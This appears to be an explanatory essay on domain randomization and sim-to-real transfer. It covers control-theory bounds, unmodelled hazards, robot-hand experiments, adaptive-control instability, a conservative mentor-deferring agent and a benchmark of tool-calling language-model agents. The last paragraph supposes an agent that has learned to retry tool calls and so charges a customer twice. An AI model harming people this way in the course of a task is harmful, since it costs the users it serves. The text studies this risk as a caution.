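Chen and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, but joint angles and motor voltages are continuous. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) study a classic problem with continuous states and actions. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus random noise. The controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix to get the input, and the cost is a weighted sum of the squares of the state and the input. Engineers estimate the unknown linear function from N experiments with random inputs and compute a confidence region around the estimate, which shrinks as N grows.

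The comparison covers three ways to choose the controller. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact. Robust control minimizes the largest regret over the confidence region. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over systems drawn evenly from that region.

Averaging is more cautious here than it was for the walking robot, because a controller that fails to stabilize a system has an infinite long-run cost. In an example from the paper, the state is a single number that grows by 5% per step without control, but the engineers estimate 1%. The certainty-equivalent controller reduces the growth by 4.24 percentage points, so the real state still grows by 0.76% per step. If the engineers randomize the growth rate between −5% and 7%, any controller that fails on a noticeable share of these systems has an infinite average cost. The chosen controller must therefore reduce growth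 by at least about 7 points, which also stabilizes the real system.

Fujinami and colleagues prove that with enough data, the excess cost of domain randomization falls in proportion to 1/N. Apart from constant factors, this matches certainty equivalence, and no method can do better. Their bound for robust control also falls as 1/N but can be larger. The bound for domain randomization is roughly the sum of the costs of uncertainty in each parameter, while the bound for robust control is roughly the largest of these costs times the number of parameters. If one of ten parameters contributes 10 units and the others contribute 1 each, the bounds are proportional to 19 for domain randomization and 100 for robust control.

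The result for domain randomization depends on the range shrinking as data accumulate. The bound includes a term proportional to the variance of the sampling distribution, so if the range's width is fixed, that term remains however many experiments the engineers run.

The guarantee also holds only after a minimum number of experiments. The minimum that Fujinami and colleagues could prove is larger for domain randomization than for certainty equivalence, because they could not rule out a controller that does well on average but very badly on systems close to the real one. The same weakness adds the factor M to the bounds for finite classes. In their simulations, however, domain randomization and robust control both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilize a three-variable system, over 500 repetitions. Domain randomization then improved faster than robust control. It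 also beat certainty equivalence on a simulated pendulum when data were scarce.

The proofs assume that training finds the controller with the lowest average cost. Fujinami's team had no proof that their training algorithm does this, although it worked in their simulations. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) presents an algorithm that provably keeps the systems stable and lowers the average cost over the sampled systems at every step. Under an additional condition, it converges to the best controller. Both papers leave nonlinear systems to future work. They also leave out the case where the real system falls outside the class, even though Fujinami and colleagues consider robustness to such errors a key reason for domain randomization's success in robotics.

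The bounds of Chen and colleagues on the sim-to-real gap with domain randomization require a finite set of actions. Fujinami and colleagues bounded the gap for continuous actions in 2025, but only for linear systems and with real data to set the randomization range. Xu and Tran wrote in June 2026 that, to their knowledge, all known bounds require at least a finite set of actions. Fujinami and colleagues' result is an exception, but the statement still holds for nonlinear robots that transfer without any real data.

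The finite set of states may be a more serious restriction than the finite set of actions. A digital controller can only send a finite number of voltages, and the general bound does not depend on how many actions there are. But dividing the states into a finite grid makes D include the time needed to reach one exact cell. If noise spreads each of a robot's twelve joints over ten cells, the robot hits a particular cell only about once in a trillion attempts. The proof of the general bound uses D only to limit how much better one starting state can be than another, so a much smaller number might work there. The proof for distinguishable simulators, however, requires the robot to travel to particular states.

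The linear theory covers balancing, the easier half of Xu and Tran's pendulum task. A pendulum on a cart behaves almost linearly close to upright, and they trained the balancing controller in a single accurate simulator without randomization. It kept the real pendulum upright even after taps that tilted it by up to 14 degrees. The swing-up is strongly nonlinear, and no bound of this kind covers it with continuous actions. After the wheel broke, they smoothed the motor commands and trained the swing-up controller with randomized parameters, gradually widening the ranges. In all of their experiments, this controller brought the pendulum close enough to upright for the balancing controller to take over.

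## Hazards the simulator never models

The guarantees for a transferred policy hold only if the real system is in the simulator class or very close to it. A real robot can fall outside the class for different reasons, and randomization helps much more with some than with others.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Sometimes a known parameter has a real value outside its randomization range. If designers train on frictions from 0.4 to 0.6 and the real floor has a friction of 0.3, their simulator could have produced that floor, but they never sampled it. In the pendulum study by Rizvi and Tomar, the widest band around the initial guess stopped at a mass of 1.5, while the hidden pendulum had a mass of 2. Designers have a good chance of noticing such an error, since a wrong mass or friction affects every trial, and they can fix it by measuring the parameter or widening the range. This kind of error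 probably explains at least part of the 2018 block policy's decline on a modified hand.

In other cases, the designers know the physics engine lacks a mechanism and imitate it. For example, Andrychowicz and colleagues used a slack variable to imitate tendon backlash. Leaving out all their imitated effects cut the median number of rotations from 13 to 2, so even a crude imitation can help a lot.

An unmodelled hazard is a way of failing that occurs in no simulator of the class. The designers may not have thought of it, or may have judged it too rare or too hard to simulate. Drawing more simulators or widening the ranges never produces it. Whether something is an unmodelled hazard depends on what the designers know, because once someone has noticed it, they can often add a rough imitation to the simulator. It then becomes an unmodelled effect like backlash.

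### A loose cover

Suppose a walking robot makes the same trip many times. It can take a 10-step shortcut or a 20-step detour, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. On the real shortcut, a loose cover gives way in 1% of crossings, and the resulting fall has a penalty of 1,000. In every simulator, the cover is as solid as the rest of the floor.

| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Return in simulation | −1 | −2 |
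| Average return on the real floor | −11 | −2 |

Each crossing saves 1 and loses 10 on average. The robot has a 99% chance of surviving each crossing, and so a 37% chance of surviving 100.

Widening the friction range never changes the choice. If a slippery floor makes the robot take twice as many steps, the penalty is 2 for the shortcut and 4 for the detour, so the shortcut is still better. The shortcut has the higher return in every simulator, so it also wins on every cautious objective: the mean over the worst tenth of simulators, the worst case and the largest regret, which is zero. Those objectives can favour a safer route when a disaster is rare but present in the simulators, but here no simulator includes the disaster. Memory doesn't help either, because even if the policy identifies the friction perfectly, the right action in simulation is to take the shortcut at every friction value.

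Adding random falls to make the robot generally more careful might instead strengthen its preference for the shortcut. Suppose the simulated robot has a 0.1% chance of falling at every step, wherever it is, again with a penalty of 1,000. The chance of a fall is then about 1% on the shortcut and 2% on the detour. The shortcut's return becomes about −11 and the detour's about −22, so the shortcut's advantage grows from 1 to 11. The robot learns to spend as little time walking as possible, so it crosses the cover. Scattering weak spots evenly over the simulated floor would have the same effect.

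A robot might detect a loose cover with its camera, since the cover usually has a visible rim. But in simulation no marking on the floor predicts a fall. If the designers also randomize the floor's textures, they train the policy to ignore visual details like that rim.

The shortcut stops being worthwhile once the chance of a fall on it exceeds 0.1%, because 0.001 × 1,000 equals the saving of 1. Designers who suspected the cover could therefore underestimate its failure rate almost tenfold and still train a policy that goes round it. They need to know that covers can give way, and where, but they don't need an accurate failure rate.

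Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the hazard. Robotics researchers often test a policy on the real machine 10 to 30 times. The robot has a 90% chance of missing the cover in ten crossings and a 74% chance of missing it in thirty. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would need about 3,000 crossings without a fall.

### Protection by accident

The example is deliberately unfavourable, because nothing in the simulators resembles the hazard. Simulators often include something with a similar effect. Lee's four-legged robot walked through mud and snow after training only on rigid ground, apparently because a foot that sinks affects the body in much the same way as a foot that lands lower than expected.

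Random forces are the most general way to get this kind of protection, and Valassakis and colleagues relied on them alone in one version of their training. They add a term to the simulator's equation of motion:

$$M(q)\,\dot v + c(q,v) = \tau + \sum_k J_k(q)^{\top} f_k + f_r .$$

Here q and v are the positions and velocities of everything that can move, M holds the masses and inertias, c covers gravity and similar forces, and τ is the torque from the motors. The sum converts contact and other outside forces f_k into their effects on the joints and objects. The new term f_r is a random force on each joint and object, which the simulator draws at every time step from a uniform distribution centred on zero. Applying random forces keeps the simulation physically consistent, whereas shifting objects at random would not.

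The argument for injecting random forces is that most of the physics missing from a simulator also acts through forces. A real arm with unmodelled friction roughly obeys the same equation as the simulated arm, with friction in place of the injected force. The method gives the policy no way to learn about the particular arm it is on. Valassakis's team wanted only to spread the simulated states widely enough to include the real ones. On the real arm, the method worked at least as well as randomizing the parameters, though the tasks were fairly simple. Rizvi and Tomar attribute the apparent conflict with their own result to the simulators, since their pendulum simulator had the correct equations and the arm's simulator did not.

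Random forces drawn independently at each step prepare a policy poorly for a steady push. Suppose each force is uniform between −F and F. The average of 100 draws then has a standard deviation of about 0.06F, so a real force that pushes one way with strength 0.5F for 100 steps is nearly nine standard deviations from the average of zero, and the policy will almost never have practised against anything like it. Real missing forces are often steady or depend on position, as when a cable always pulls a finger back. The random neural network that Akkaya and colleagues used to disturb the robot hand avoids this problem, because it keeps the same weights for a whole episode and can push the same way whenever the hand is in the same position. The network distorted the motor commands and also applied forces and torques to the object. Akkaya's team argues that a powerful enough network could imitate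 any effect in the hand's motors, but this argument doesn't cover hazards in the surroundings.

The way designers set the forces also limits which hazards they cover. Valassakis's team ran a fixed movement several times on the real arm and in simulation, and adjusted the force ranges until the simulated paths varied about as much as the real ones. They allowed themselves up to two more adjustments after seeing how the trained policies performed. A hazard that does not occur in those few runs does not affect the ranges.

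Even when the forces used in training resemble the hazard, the robot mainly learns to recover from it. A robot that has practised with pushes and uneven ground may well keep its balance if the loose cover sinks by a few centimetres. But it will still choose the shortcut, so it has to recover reliably. With a 1% chance of collapse and a penalty of 1,000, the robot must recover from 90% of collapses for the shortcut to break even. Practice with pushes won't help if the cover opens onto a shaft.

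### What the Rubik's Cube hand could withstand

The best-known evidence that policies can handle disturbances they never trained on comes from the OpenAI robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. Akkaya's team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied several of its fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. They report that the hand could still make several face turns and flips under each condition.

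"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" shows on video the hand working with its fingers tied together, with a glove on, and while the cube is poked. It reports no success rates for these trials and doesn't compare them with undisturbed trials, in which the best policy completed all 43 moves in only two of ten attempts. The videos show that the disturbances did not stop the hand immediately, but not how much worse they made it perform. Some of the disturbances were also fairly close to the training conditions. Poking the cube resembles the random forces applied to it in training, and a glove changes friction and contact, which training varied widely. Tying the fingers together is less like the training conditions.

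The team measured the effects of perturbations in simulation, in 10,000 trials of 50 flips each. Besides wiping the policy's memory and redrawing the physics mid-trial, both covered earlier, they tested disabling a random joint so that it could not move. The published list of training randomizations includes joint limits, joint friction and motor strength, but not disabled joints, so the policy had probably never encountered this damage in that form. The chance of failure rose sharply when the joint stopped working, then fell gradually as the trial went on, so the policy was adjusting to the damage.

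The policy adjusted only partly. Hands that lost a joint during the trial never did as well as hands that started without it, which never matched intact hands. Akkaya's team suggests that the policy may have inferred some properties of the hand early on and been slow to update them, or that it had less experience with the damaged hand. The simulated evidence is therefore more reliable than the videos, but a frozen joint limits motion in a way the simulator can express, and the team could test it because they had thought of it.

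*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* also reports that, on the real hand, the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck on a difficult face turn for a while. The paper's guess, which it did not test with measurements, is that the policy's memory lost the information needed for flipping after several seconds of input from a nearly motionless cube. If that is right, the same memory that lets a policy adapt can also cause it to make mistakes in unusual conditions.

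### Screw holes, a ball and broken tendons

The real hand used in 2018 had screw holes in its surface that the simulated hand lacked. An edge of the block sometimes caught in a hole, and the policy got stuck. Andrychowicz's team does not report how often this happened, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the gap between 50 rotations in simulation and 13 on the real hand.

Training did include random forces on the block, but these were about a tenth of the block's weight and gave the policy no practice with a caught edge. When an edge catches in a hole, the hole resists with as much force as the finger applies, for as long as the finger pushes or until the edge slips out. A hole, unlike soft fingertips, would have been easy to simulate.

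The same team tried a ball, and the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They suggested that this was either because they had not randomized any of the simulator's settings for rolling, or because rolling objects may be much more sensitive to imperfections such as screw holes. If rolling friction was the cause, better randomization could fix the problem, but if the holes were the cause, no choice of ranges would have helped because the simulator did not model them. Nobody ran an experiment to distinguish the two explanations. Akkaya's team did vary rolling friction in the following year's Rubik's Cube training, but a cube is a poor test of rolling.

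For other hazards, the teams changed the real world instead of the simulator. Debris from the hand collected on the block and interfered with the cameras, so Andrychowicz's team wiped the block with a sticky cloth between trials and put a white background behind it. The hand also broke often, most commonly at the wrist joint that carries the greatest load, and repairs tended to change how it behaved. Simulated tendons never snap, so training encouraged the policy to be gentle with them only as far as the rewards did. Andrychowicz's team smoothed the motor commands to avoid damage. Akkaya's team later fitted a larger wrist pulley, which made the tendon last more than three times as long. They also manually lowered the motors' force limits and built a monitoring system that detected breakages, such as snapped tendons, as they happened.

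These measures work even if the policy has learned nothing about the hazard. A force limit protects a tendon whether or not the simulator includes tendons. A barrier in front of the shortcut would protect the walking robot better than any amount of training, but someone has to find the cover first.

### When adaptation goes wrong

Control engineers met a version of this problem in the 1980s. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs to suit a machine whose parameters are unknown. By 1980, theorists had proved that certain adaptive controllers stay stable whatever the parameter values, provided the machine obeys equations of the assumed form. Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that such controllers can become unstable when the machine has fast dynamics that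 those equations omit, as every real machine does.

Their standard example is small enough to work through. The designers assume that the output y responds to the input u according to

$$\dot y = -y + 2u ,$$

and they use the controller u = k_r r − k y, where r is the command and k the feedback gain. They want y to follow a model output y_m, which responds smoothly to r. With e = y − y_m as the error, the controller adjusts its two gains by

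$$\dot k = \gamma\, e\, y, \qquad \dot k_r = -\gamma\, e\, r ,$$

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the output is too high, the feedback gain goes up and the command gain goes down. Under the assumed equation, deviations die away at a rate of 1 + 2k, so a higher feedback gain only makes the machine settle faster. There appears to be no danger in letting k grow.

The real machine also has a lag about fifteen times as fast as the main response, which is easy to overlook. With this lag included, the machine is stable only while

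$$229 + 458\,k < 31 \times 259 ,$$

which means k below about 17. At that limit, it oscillates at about 16 radians per second, or two and a half cycles a second.

When the command is constant and the measured output has a small ripple at that frequency, the command gain settles where the average error is zero. The average of e·y then equals the average of e², which is positive as long as there is any ripple, so the feedback gain keeps slowly rising. In simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, the output followed the model closely for a long time and then diverged, so someone who watched only the early period would have judged the controller a success.

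A policy with memory that trained on randomized simulators is a kind of adaptive controller, so the warning is relevant, but the analogy is loose. The policy's weights do not change after training, and its commands usually have fixed limits. It also trained in simulators with delays and noise, where overly aggressive corrections would have reduced its reward. Randomizing delay already guards against something like the missing lag. When the delay was left out, as in the policy trained with ideal motors, the legs of Hwangbo's robot shook. Still, the 1985 result shows that covering every value of the known parameters gives no assurance about dynamics outside the equations. The controller in that example was unsafe because its design relied on a proof that higher gains were always safe.

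Control engineers responded by capping the gains or by stopping adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected noise. Both fixes require an estimate of how large the neglected effects can be, so they work only for missing dynamics that someone has bounded.

### Filling known gaps with real data

Designers who know what their simulator lacks can sometimes obtain it from the real robot. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations*, did this for tightening nuts and driving screws with a five-fingered hand on an arm. Simulating screw threads accurately is difficult and slow, and so is simulating touch. They therefore trained in three stages:

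1. In simulation, a policy learned to turn a simple object on a hinge, with no threads. The team randomized its mass, size and friction, along with the strength of the joint control.
2. On the real robot, a person steered the arm and decided when to run the learned finger motion. The team recorded the joint positions and the readings of the touch sensors in all five fingertips.
3. A new policy learned to imitate these recordings, using touch and a short history of readings.

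The screwdriver recordings took roughly three hours, in 72 runs of two to three minutes each. The team tested each method ten times and measured progress as the share of the necessary turns that the hand completed.

| Method on the real robot | Average progress with the screwdriver |
|---|---|
| Simulator-trained policy, used directly | 41.6% |
| Replay of recorded demonstrations | 50.8% |
| Imitation without touch or history | 69.2% |
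| Imitation with touch and history | 95.0% |

The simulator-trained policy never finished a screw, despite domain randomization in training. Small tilts of the screwdriver accumulated until it slipped, and the policy could not detect them by touch or move the wrist to correct them. It could not succeed with nuts because the arm did not follow the nut down the bolt. The final policy, which used touch and history, averaged between 95% and 99% progress on four nut shapes, two of which were not in the recordings. Because this policy also gained touch sensors and the use of the arm, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the threads.

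This reply is strong when the gap is known and appears in every run, but much weaker for a rare hazard like the loose cover. A hazard that occurs in 1% of runs has only about an even chance of appearing in 72 recordings. If it did, it would probably ruin the run, and Hsieh and colleagues compare their approach to a form of imitation learning that keeps only successful trials. With the failed run discarded, the data would show no sign of the hazard.

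The operator may help more than the variety of the recordings does. An operator who sees a loose cover steers the robot around it, and a policy that imitates the operator learns the detour but not the reason for it. Hsieh's team also dragged the fingers away from the nut and turned the screwdriver backwards, which had not happened in training, and the policy recovered. As with the Rubik's Cube, they showed these recoveries but did not count them.

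### An agent that avoids the unprecedented

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) addresses hazards that nobody has identified. It defines an idealized agent that considers an enormous class of possible worlds and weights each one by how well it has predicted events so far. The agent takes the most probable worlds until their combined weight passes a threshold, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. At any step it may instead defer to a mentor, which could be a person or a controller known to be safe.

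"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" studies an agent that plans for the worst case over a set of plausible world models and can defer to a mentor. The paper proves that if the set is large enough, the agent is very unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if the designers never specified which events worried them. It also proves that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and defers less and less.

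The proof depends on the class containing, for every world in which crossing the cover is safe, another world that has the same past events but turns disastrous when the robot first steps on the cover. No past event can rule out this second world, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it and takes the detour. Training for the worst case over the walking robot's simulators is also pessimistic, but it still selects the shortcut because every one of those simulators has a solid floor.

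Cohen and Hutter's guarantee requires the true world to be in the class, as do the bounds of Chen and colleagues. This assumption is much easier to accept here because the class can include every world that a computer program could describe, but nobody can compute what the agent would do with a class that large. The guarantee also requires an available, competent mentor, and it does not apply to accidents that the mentor causes. If the mentor habitually takes the shortcut, stepping on the cover is not unprecedented, so the theorem does not rule it out.

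The agent would also refuse a solid shortcut that its mentor had never used, for the same reason that it refuses the loose one. This would be worthwhile for the walking robot, which would lose 1 per trip instead of an average of 10. A robot that has to explore unfamiliar places would encounter far more unprecedented situations and would have to ask for help often, at least at first.

### A test with whole types of failure left out

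Most robot experiments test a policy on conditions that the designers either varied in training or came across afterwards. A cleaner test is to deliberately leave one type of disturbance out of training and see whether training on the others helps the policy handle it. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentRobustBench* with software agents rather than robots. The agents are language models that answer requests by calling tools, such as a weather service or a database.

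The benchmark has 199 ordinary tasks and 22 ways of disturbing them, in four groups:

- noisy wording, such as typing errors in the request;
- confusing alternatives, such as a second tool with the same name;
- misleading labels, such as a more expensive tool whose name suggests that it is cheap;
- runtime errors, such as a timeout or a rejected login, which arise only when the agent calls the tool.

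The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on examples from the first three groups, none with runtime errors. They did not expect the training to help with runtime errors. They compared the model with a published one that had the same starting point and training method but learned from clean examples.

| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Success after a runtime error |
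|---|---|---|
| Before the tool training | 61% | 37% |
| Trained on clean examples | 64% | 32% |
| Trained on disturbed examples, no runtime errors | 64% | 41% |

The benchmark tests types of disturbance left out of training, and some of the benefit of training transferred to them. The drop in success after a runtime error was about 27% smaller than for the model trained on clean examples. Part of that improvement only reverses the effect of training on clean examples, which had made the model worse at handling errors. Compared with the starting model, the gain is about 4 percentage points.

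In a second experiment, training only on noisy wording and confusing alternatives raised success on misleading labels from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that also included misleading labels raised it to 30.3%, so training without them gave a little over a third of the gain.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to persistence. After a runtime error, the model trained on clean examples often gave up and told the user that the tool had failed. Training on disturbed examples cut these cases from 380 to about 240 of 1,194 tests. Wrong calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 460, so the model was retrying more often but was no more accurate after a failure.

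This test rewards persistence, because the error occurs only on the first call and the model gets full credit for calling the right tool again. When the team repeated the timeout on retries, up to three timeouts in total, the success rate of the model trained on clean examples fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They did not report the same test for the model trained on disturbed examples, so it is unclear whether that model would have kept trying. Persistence would be harmful for some failures. For example, if a payment service charges the customer and then times out before confirming, an agent that has learned to retry will charge the customer twice.
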